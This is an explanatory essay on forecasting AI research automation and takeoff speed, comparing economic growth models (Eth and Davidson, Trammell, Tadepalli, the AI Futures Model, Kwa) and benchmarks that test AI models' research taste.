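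Results in AI research seem to follow some pattern, because developers routinely use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, but these predictions can fail. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable changes may look modest, or even harmful, at small scale. A company short of computing power might have the right idea, test it only at small scale and reject it.

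Computing power can also limit how much a new idea improves AI capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training computation to exploit them. Suppose a company has enough computation to exploit a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and automated research produces a hundredfold improvement. Capabilities rise tenfold and then stop rising until computation has grown another tenfold, which takes 20 months at the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year.

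The shortage of computing power might not last. The supply grows severalfold each year, while the supply of human ideas grows slowly. If the computing power needed for each test stayed the same, companies would soon be able to test everything their researchers proposed. Ideas would then be scarce, and AI's lack of insight would start to matter. But if a convincing test needs a model nearly as big as the latest ones, tests will need more computing power as the supply grows, and the shortage will remain.

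### What evidence would decide between them

The people in these disputes reject different parts of the argument for a delay:

| View | Does progress need new concepts? | Can AI supply them? | Do people's ideas set the pace? | Expected takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Yes, a few deep ones | Yes | No | Fast |
| Hanson in 2008 | Mostly small improvements | Not central to his case | No, progress is spread across many organisations | Gradual |
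| Ruthenis | Yes, a few | Language models can't | Yes | Late, then very fast |
| Kokotajlo | Not for automating most AI research | Yes, after that | No | Fast |
| Most of Forethought's interviewees | Not the main constraint | Yes, by assumption | No, experiments do | Perhaps 2 to 20 times today's pace |

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts with similarly opposed views tried to agree on what evidence would change their minds. They found this difficult because both sides could explain away unwelcome results. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a limit to their intelligence, while another blames bad software tools that somebody will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, one person expects the rest to follow, while another thinks AI has only done the easy ones.

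AI companies could help show whether progress needs new concepts by repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on their latest models and publishing how much of the gain came from each change. If two or three changes accounted for most of the gain, that would support Yudkowsky and Ruthenis, especially if no amount of tuning would have led to those changes. If the gain came from hundreds of small changes, that would support Hanson.

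Toner and colleagues suggest testing whether AI can supply new concepts by tracking the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author, and by comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI and by people. A company that let AI choose most of its expensive experiments would show confidence in the AI's judgement, although it might also do so because its competitors did.

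Ruthenis proposed a stricter test in his exchange with Kokotajlo. He would change his mind if a model could solve increasingly hard research problems when given more time to think, without needing more human supervision. Keeping the best of thousands of separate attempts would not count. Kokotajlo thought a test of roughly this kind was fair, and that AI would probably pass it before reaching AGI.

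The easiest part to test is whether progress depends on people's ideas, at least for a company willing to experiment on its own research teams. It could double some teams' computing power, give others better AI assistants, and leave the rest unchanged. If extra computing power helped most, Forethought's interviewees would be right that computing power is the main constraint. If neither change helped much, the teams would probably be limited by a lack of good ideas.

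## Takeoff models in which many weak researchers replace a strong one

If AI could do all of a research team's routine work but had none of the team's good ideas, takeoff forecasters would have to decide how to add up its work. Some economists treat all research as a single quantity, so enough mediocre work can replace any amount of brilliant work. Others divide research into tasks, so a task that AI can't do may limit how much all the others contribute.

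### One number for all research

In their analysis of a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. They illustrate the feedback loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months.

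The outcome depends on whether each doubling of software takes more than twice as much research as the previous one. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It equals λ/β in the growth equation, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

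To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in some field with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

| Field | Returns to software (r) |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
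| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They trust the image recognition figure most, although its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure uses the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States as a crude measure of research. The figures mostly leave out techniques that developers apply after training and entirely new capabilities, each of which they think might double r. Allowing for both, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

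*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. Its central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most central estimates therefore favour an explosion, but many of the ranges include a fizzle.

All these estimates come from research by humans, who contributed ideas as well as execution. If a field's progress depended on both good ideas and careful execution, doubling only the execution should achieve less than doubling the whole team did. The historical value of r would then be too high for AI that lacks insight, and the data can't show by how much.

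### First-year students and Alec Radford

Eth and Davidson convert any gain in ability into the number of extra copies that would have the same effect on research. They apply the same conversion to weak systems, so if the first AI researchers need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them do the work of a few thousand experts.

Someone who believes the no-insight hypothesis could therefore enter a lower quality for each AI researcher. In the earlier example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, software doubled ten times in 26 months. If each AI researcher were only a tenth as good, progress at every level of software would be 6.3 times slower, and the ten doublings would take almost 14 years. Ten times as many copies would bring the time back to 26 months. Even without the extra copies, each doubling would still be shorter than the last, because lower quality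 doesn't affect whether λ is larger than β, so in this kind of model poor researchers can delay an explosion but can't prevent it.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a first-year computer science student is worth a thousandth of Radford, then 1,001 students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds it implausible that some number of students would be enough, whatever fraction one picks.

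He is right about some kinds of research but not all. A thousand students could probably beat Radford at trying out settings for a training run. Their thousands of suggestions might also include his best idea, but somebody would have to recognise it. Whether many weaker researchers can replace a strong one depends on the task, which is a good reason to model the tasks separately.

Eth and Davidson assume AI that can do everything a remote researcher does, including having ideas. The objection therefore does not refute them on their own terms. If early advanced AI lacks insight, their result doesn't apply to it, however many copies a company can run.

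### Limits to working in parallel

A very large number of researchers might not help much even if each one were brilliant. The exponent λ allows for some duplicated effort, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ = 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 63,000 times as fast, or a year's progress in just over eight minutes.

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of researchers could make R&D arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and no number of them could finish that in ten minutes.

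Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning anything that lets many researchers divide up a problem, work on it at once and combine their results. Examples are an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

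Whether there is an explosion then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

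A value of r above 1 is necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but not sufficient. He doesn't estimate which case applies, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. History is little help if, as he thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them all at once.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at a time but don't make any single one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI copies can share code, logs and memories, so he expects a large but limited one-time improvement in coordination.

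He also argues that copies of one model tend to have the same biases and so miss the same things. A hundred Einsteins, he writes, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

If a hundred researchers each have an independent 1% chance of finding an idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. If they are instead identical copies of one such researcher and always find it or miss it together, the chance is still 1%, even with a million copies. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since language models give varied answers even to the same question. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

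He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much further the larger groups get. If a thousand agents got no further than ten did, they might be duplicating each other's work, or they might all lack the same idea. An experimenter could tell which by giving them the idea and running the test again.

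### Dividing research into tasks

Economists who divide research into tasks use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the scarcest task limits output, just as a car factory with too few engines gains nothing from extra wheels. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps a little, but a neglected task still limits the total.

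Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extends Cotra's biological anchors in this way, with σ set at 0.67. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and guessed that doing all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%. He gave a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

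He estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed it up only about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. But every task in his model becomes automatable at some level of effective compute, so AI would eventually do even a task that needed insight, though late in the sequence.

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of automation, uses a σ of 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. These values, like Davidson's, are based on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour across the economy, so they are weak evidence about whether more experiments can replace a missing idea.

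In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much AI could speed up research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress. (Charles Jones, whose growth equation most takeoff models use, is a different economist.)

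Benjamin Jones mostly uses a value equivalent to σ = 0.5, at which total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, total output is 1. If one task becomes infinitely productive, total output rises only to 2.

He assumes that a third of research spending now goes to machines of all kinds and the rest to people. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, and were infinitely good at those too, it would go 4 times as fast, and at 90% it would go 225 times as fast. Speeding research up tenfold therefore requires automating at least about half of the human tasks, however clever the AI is. If 60% are automated, a tenfold speedup requires machines a hundred times as productive as they are now, but if 80% are automated,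 they need to be only ten times as productive.

His evidence for strong bottlenecks is suggestive. His 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated a median σ of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but it compared teams of people, not people with machines. He also observes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him his whole life by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one task achieves little, but weaker evidence about AI that speeds up nine tasks in ten.

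Jones treats creative search like any other task, so the no-insight hypothesis fits easily into his model as a claim that people will have to keep doing some of the tasks.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli uses a model of this kind to ask whether AI research could sustain a software intelligence explosion. In his model, better software raises both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks). He counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what companies use for training and experiments.

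As the level of software A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. Tadepalli proves that an explosion requires both of these conditions:

efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The efficiency condition also appears in models that represent research with a single number. In the earlier worked example, doubling A doubled the number of AI researchers, so η was 1 and the condition was λ > β. The capability condition is new, and requires the human share to shrink fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It is easier to meet when σ is high, because AI's work can then partly make up for what people don't do.

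Both conditions are needed. If only efficiency improves fast enough, a company has more and more AI labour for tasks such as coding, but the few tasks that still need people determine the pace of research. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do nearly every task, but the company has to spread its chips over more tasks and doesn't gain enough AI researchers to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

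To check the conditions against data, Tadepalli divides each kind of progress by the growth in research staff. He estimates that the amount of AI work a chip can do at a given quality has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns on efficiency are 1.07, barely above the required 1. The returns on capability are 3.45, which looks much safer.

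The capability figure is the one that matters for insight, and it is measured indirectly. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then estimates how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After ten doublings, people would do about 0.01% of the work they did at the start.

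That estimate comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks of more than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, although the returns on capability would still be above 1. The bigger problem is that the tasks are ranked by length, and the longest are not necessarily the most original. A new idea might come in an afternoon or not at all, and few if any of the METR tasks Tadepalli uses are hard because they require one.

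Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered reasonable:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that end in an explosion, taken from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, because he thinks the data about past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, and knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether there is an explosion.

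Efficiency is the tighter of the two constraints in 80% of the draws. If that is right, a moderate lack of insight might not change the outcome, because efficiency would usually be the limit. But every draw assumes that longer horizons keep shrinking the human share, so the draws don't cover the case where AI remains unable to do some tasks.

Tadepalli's model also keeps part of the assumption he criticises, because it treats better work as equivalent to more work within a single task. If choosing a research direction is one of the tasks, an AI that can do it, however badly, can make up for poor judgement by doing more of it. He considers this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That is probably true for coding or data cleaning, but the Radford objection is strongest when the task is having ideas.

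### The ceiling on research capacity

Tadepalli also derives a limit on how much AI labour can achieve while people still do some of the work. Let s be the share of research tasks that only people can do. Then:

highest possible research capacity = human-only capacity × s^(−1/(1−σ))

The limit is the product of two factors. If people do only a fraction s of the tasks, the whole human workforce can concentrate on those, so each gets 1/s times as much labour as before. Abundant AI work on the other tasks partly compensates for the shortage of human work, which gives a further factor of s^(−σ/(1−σ)). With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.61, the factors are 10 and about 37, and their product is about 366.

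| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.2 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 46 times | 366 times |

A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get close to the highest of these ceilings. With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce raises capacity 68-fold, and 10,000 times the human workforce raises it 315-fold. An infinite amount of AI labour would add only another 16%.

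When people do a tenth of the tasks, the value of σ changes the ceiling by a factor of more than 30. Tadepalli says nobody has estimated σ for AI researchers working alongside human ones. The closest study found that computing power and research labour substitute easily for each other if one counts all research computing, but hardly at all if one counts only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

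### If insight stays human

Now suppose that insight makes up a fixed share of the tasks, and that no increase in A makes AI able to do that share. Tadepalli does not consider this case, but the result follows from his formula for the ceiling. The human share falls until only insight is left. Research capacity then has a fixed upper limit, while ideas keep getting harder to find. The growth rate must eventually fall towards zero, so there can be no software intelligence explosion, however efficient AI becomes.

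Of his two conditions, the one on capability fails if a fixed share of tasks requires insight. He assumes that each 1% increase in A shrinks the human share by μ%, whatever the level of A. But the percentage reduction from each 1% increase would fall to zero as AI ran out of other tasks to take over.

The speed-up before then could still be very large. The next table uses the earlier example's λ, β and first doubling time of 4.5 months. It assumes unlimited AI labour from the start and a fixed number of people, so it shows the fastest progress the formula allows.

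| Insight's share of tasks | σ | Initial speed-up | Doublings of A before growth is back to its starting rate | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | None | – | 46 years |
| 50% | 0 | 1.7 times | 1.3 | 26 years |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2.2 | 18 years |
| 50% | 0.61 | 4.1 times | 3.4 | 11 years |
| 10% | 0 | 6.3 times | 4.4 | 7 years |
| 10% | 0.4 | 22 times | 7.4 | 2 years |
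| 10% | 0.61 | 113 times | 11.4 | 5 months |

The takeoff in the last row is faster than the 26-month explosion in the earlier example, because the earlier one had to build up its AI workforce from a modest start. A takeoff without an explosion can therefore still be fast. If ideas are a small part of research and other work can partly replace them, a forecaster who cares about the next thousandfold improvement could ignore the lack of insight. If ideas are half of research, the lack of insight has a large effect at every value of σ in the table.

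Early measurements might not reveal whether AI can learn to produce insight. Suppose people still do half the work, a fifth of their work is insight, and each doubling of AI's time horizon automates 60% of their other work. After one doubling, people would do 26% of all the work, compared with 20% if AI could learn to do everything. An error in the survey could easily hide that difference. After four doublings, the figures would be 11% and 1.3%.

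The table also overstates the ceiling on capacity because Tadepalli treats all human researchers as interchangeable, which assumes that an engineer who no longer has to write code is as good a source of ideas as anyone else. The Radford problem therefore applies to people as well as AI. If the engineers have no more good ideas than before, moving them to insight work adds nothing, and the factor of 1/s disappears. If insight makes up 10% of tasks, the ceiling then falls from 366 to 37 at σ = 0.61, and from 46 to 4.6 at σ = 0.4. At σ = 0, AI would not speed up research.

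That last case is too pessimistic, since people who can test their ideas sooner usually have better ideas afterwards. But a low σ seems more realistic for insight than for most research tasks. A huge automated search can replace some ideas, as it did in FunSearch, if a computer can score the results with little compute. But when each test takes weeks on thousands of chips, more execution is a poor substitute for knowing what to try.

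## Takeoff models that give research judgement its own term

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has a separate input for research taste, meaning knowing what to try. The forecasters expect improvements in taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. If early advanced AI had poor taste that never improved, the model would no longer produce its fastest takeoffs.

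### How the model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, a system that could use 5% of a company's computing power to match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it equals that of the best human researcher. A system at that level is a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

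The same equations apply in every stage. The central one is a product:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimenting a company gets done, and depends on its coding labour and its computing power for experiments. Taste is how much the company gains from each experiment. A company that doubles the value of its average experiment therefore progresses as fast as one that runs twice as many. Research effort then takes the place of δ × R^λ in the growth equation:

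dA/dt = research effort × A^(1−β)

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked to the forecasters and summarised how they model taste. In their model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, with each standard deviation between them multiplying taste by about 1.5. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles.

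In the model, AI replaces human researchers as its taste passes theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI. The gains therefore start small, and the average would rise by only about 12% if AI with median taste replaced everyone below the median. AI with the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would more than triple the average.

Kwa suspects that a simple average undervalues the best researchers, who can set the direction for a whole company. The forecasters had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

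### When better taste is enough

When AI has replaced the human researchers and the company's throughput stays the same, progress can accelerate only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity".

Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of A. Taste then varies as A^m, and the growth rate varies as A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The forecasters express the result as b, the length of each doubling of taste relative to the one before:

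b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median values of β and m are 0.315 and 0.248, which makes b about 1.2. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. But the inputs are very uncertain, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. In 17% it is below 0.7, roughly the value in the model behind *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario that the same group published in April 2025.

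If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones add up as follows:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.1 years | 7.4 years | 26 years |
| 1.0 times | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 times | 2.9 months | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |

Most people would call the top row a very fast takeoff, even though each doubling of taste takes longer than the last. At the median values, taste doubles only after software has become about 16 times as efficient, so five doublings of taste make software about a million times as efficient. In the top row, a company achieves this in 7.4 years without buying any chips.

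The full simulations also include growing supplies of chips and better automated coding, so takeoff is usually faster than in the table. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of the simulations go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) within a year, and 43% within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

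### Where the numbers come from

The forecasters calculate b from three estimates: how much better the top researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

The second estimate accounts for most of the difference from the *AI 2027* model. The forecasters based it on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but abilities that have been measured for a long time tend to be easy to score. If AI improves faster at those than at research taste, taste will improve too fast in the model.

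They describe their estimate of the third as fairly aggressive, meaning it assumes that ideas get harder to find only slowly. This estimate strongly affects how fast taste improves. If β were 0.6 instead of 0.315 and nothing else changed, each doubling of taste would take 2.7 times as long as the last, and the first five would take about 80 years.

According to the post, only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo says the group currently picks a time horizon and guesses what level of skill at selecting experiments goes with it. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any one parameter.

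### If AI's taste never improved

Setting m to zero keeps taste at its starting level. If throughput is also fixed, the first sixteenfold improvement in software takes about a year and a half instead of a year, and each later one takes 2.4 times as long as the one before. The same millionfold improvement, which requires five of these steps, takes 83 years instead of 7.4.

So in this model, a software intelligence explosion requires better taste. But throughput would still increase, possibly by a lot, even if AI's judgement did not improve.

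Automated coding would increase it first. In the model, extra coders working in parallel have sharply diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour has roughly the same effect as making the coders ten times as fast. Beyond some point, the company has all the code it can use and must wait for experiments to finish. The forecasters are very unsure where that point is. According to Kwa's summary, their 90% range is that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by 2 to 201 times. AI with fixed taste would be a useful tool at the bottom of this range and could produce decades of progress in a few months at the top.

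Doubling the computing power for experiments would also raise throughput, by 57% if coding labour were unlimited. If that computing power doubled every year, software could keep improving about fourfold a year at the median value of β, even if AI's taste never improved. Progress would be rapid but would depend on how fast the company could get chips.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has no separate term for taste. Kwa's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coders do, and leaves later taste out. In his model, AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it. If AI does a share f of the work, labour is 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is Tadepalli's ceiling at σ = 0.

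His median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and most simulations have research output rising between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. This is not quite a forecast for AI without insight, since the automated 99% could include a lot of research judgement. Suppose instead that people always have to do a tenth of the work. With every input at the middle of Kwa's range, the factors by 2035 are roughly these:

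| Source of extra research output | AI does 99% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 116 times | 116 times |
| More human staff | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Automation beyond the level of January 2026 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Total | about 490 times | about 300 times |

In Kwa's model, limiting AI to 90% of the work removes less than half of the output, because most of the growth comes from computing power and a company with enough chips can keep making progress however little labour it has. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so a company with poor taste also gets less from extra chips. How much a forecaster expects a lack of insight to matter therefore depends heavily on whether they think bad judgement reduces the benefit of more computing power.

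Kwa says his model forecasts when AI will automate research but can't predict the takeoff afterwards. He adds that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that progress would accelerate and compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude now does this work very well. People could spend their time setting directions, which is a small share of the work.

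If setting directions is 5% of the work, researchers who did only that could direct up to 20 times as many projects. That gain would compound only if the human share of the work kept shrinking, which would mean that AI was taking over the judgement too. Anthropic also reports that its employees, working with AI, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. If so, the company lacks the capacity to choose between ideas and test them, and AI with poor research judgement can help only with the testing.

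### Choosing ideas and having them

Taste differs from insight, but it is the model's only term for the quality of ideas, so it covers anything that makes an average experiment more valuable, including a new concept.

This hardly matters while AI is catching up with people, because human researchers supply plenty of ideas to choose from, but it matters more once AI is supposed to be far better than any human researcher. The model's third stage includes a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. If the best researcher has a taste of 3.7, this system has a taste of 3.7³, or about 51.

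Better choices alone probably could not achieve this. If each standard deviation in an idea's quality multiplied its value by 1.5, a judge who always picked the best of 100 ideas would get about 2.8 times the value of a typical idea, and one who always picked the best of 10,000 would get about 4.8 times. To reach 51 times, the AI would need somebody to come up with a better set of ideas.

The conclusion is weaker if ideas differ more in value. If each standard deviation tripled an idea's value, the best of 100 ideas would be worth about 16 times as much as a typical one, and the best of 10,000 about 69 times as much. The value of perfect judgement of existing ideas therefore depends on how much better the best idea is than the typical one, which nobody has measured for AI research. This example also leaves out another part of taste, which is learning more from each result.

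The versions of the no-insight hypothesis also affect the model differently. AI that has good ideas but can't recognise them has low taste, but it can make up for this where tests are quick and need little computing power. If AI judges well but has no ideas of its own, its taste can rise only until it reliably picks the best idea people have suggested. This second problem would do more to prevent a taste-only singularity, though the first might look worse in an early measurement.

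One reader of the post objected to treating taste as a general ability that improves with effective compute, and thinks it is closer to a stock of experience. Researchers learn which experiments are informative by running experiments or reading about them, and that knowledge becomes less useful as the field changes. A model trained on every paper starts with a large stock, but may be poor at choosing what to try after a change of paradigm.

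If he is right, holding AI's taste at its starting level is too optimistic, because taste would decline unless the AI kept learning. But faster experiments would help replenish it, so coding automation could indirectly improve taste. The AI Futures Model includes neither effect.

### Taste far beyond the human range

A taste of 51 is also a long extrapolation. It is about nine standard deviations above the median researcher, which fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether somebody so far above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good.

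One of the model's developers replied that the growth of taste eventually slows in the model as taste approaches a limit, and that exponential growth is generally a good approximation around the human range. He cited a survey with 12 responses, which he said to take "with a huge grain of salt". The survey asked how much better the top researchers' taste is than that of those at the 50th and 90th percentiles. If taste is exponential, a standard deviation should be worth the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the 50th percentile and the top. The median ratio of the two values was 1.01 when the forecasters assumed a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 when they assumed 100.

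This is a good answer for systems about as capable as the best people. It doesn't cover systems at nine standard deviations, because no researcher at that level exists to ask about. The model's limit on taste prevents absurd results at that extreme, but the forecasters also had to choose that limit without evidence from superhuman researchers.

The objection matters less for the start of takeoff. A Superhuman AI Researcher only needs research taste equal to the best human's, so the model can forecast that milestone without extrapolating beyond the human range. After that, each doubling of taste is harder to justify from data about people.

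### What happens when researchers test AI's taste

*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem worth working on) from tactical taste (designing good experiments and interpreting the results). The available tests cover both, though none is very good.

Anthropic's test mostly measures tactical taste. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

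Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic chose these cases because the researcher had made a poor decision, and it says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

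Suppose the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that researchers go off course at a share q of all such moments. Then:

share of moments at which the model does better = 0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

If researchers go wrong a tenth of the time, the model does better at 24% of moments. It would do better at half of them only if researchers went wrong about 68% of the time. The 64% is therefore not evidence that the model has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative because both figures come from the same cases, but it still comes from a company testing its own models, with one of them as the judge. Nobody carried out the suggested steps to see whether they worked.

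*TastyBench* tested strategic taste by asking models to predict which papers would be influential. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked those by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. It then showed models short descriptions of two papers at a time, without results, and asked which project was better to pursue.

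Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking the papers, even when asked directly about citations. Longer summaries of 25 of the papers did not help much. Gemini did better when it could read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. The paper uses that correlation as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and concludes that the models don't have it.

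They do not claim that the models are worse than people, because they had no human scores to compare. Citations also depend on a paper's authors' fame and access to computing power, which a model can't learn from a description of the idea. Every paper in the test had at least 20 citations, so the test couldn't show whether a model recognises ideas that would fail.

A newer benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), does include a human comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were confident. Other researchers preferred the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60%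 of the time, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Models may put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for, which would lower their scores when both proposals address the same question.

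Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion among those who were strongly confident, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with large differences in score. So on most proposals, experts barely agreed on what good taste was. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models may therefore have lacked the time or information to give a considered opinion.

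Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on this benchmark, although it had matched human experts on taste tasks with verifiable answers in P-Zero Research's early results. The tests are too different for a firm comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if AI's judgement is good mainly where somebody can check it. The near-chance score could also mean that the researchers' preferences are a poor guide to which proposals would work.

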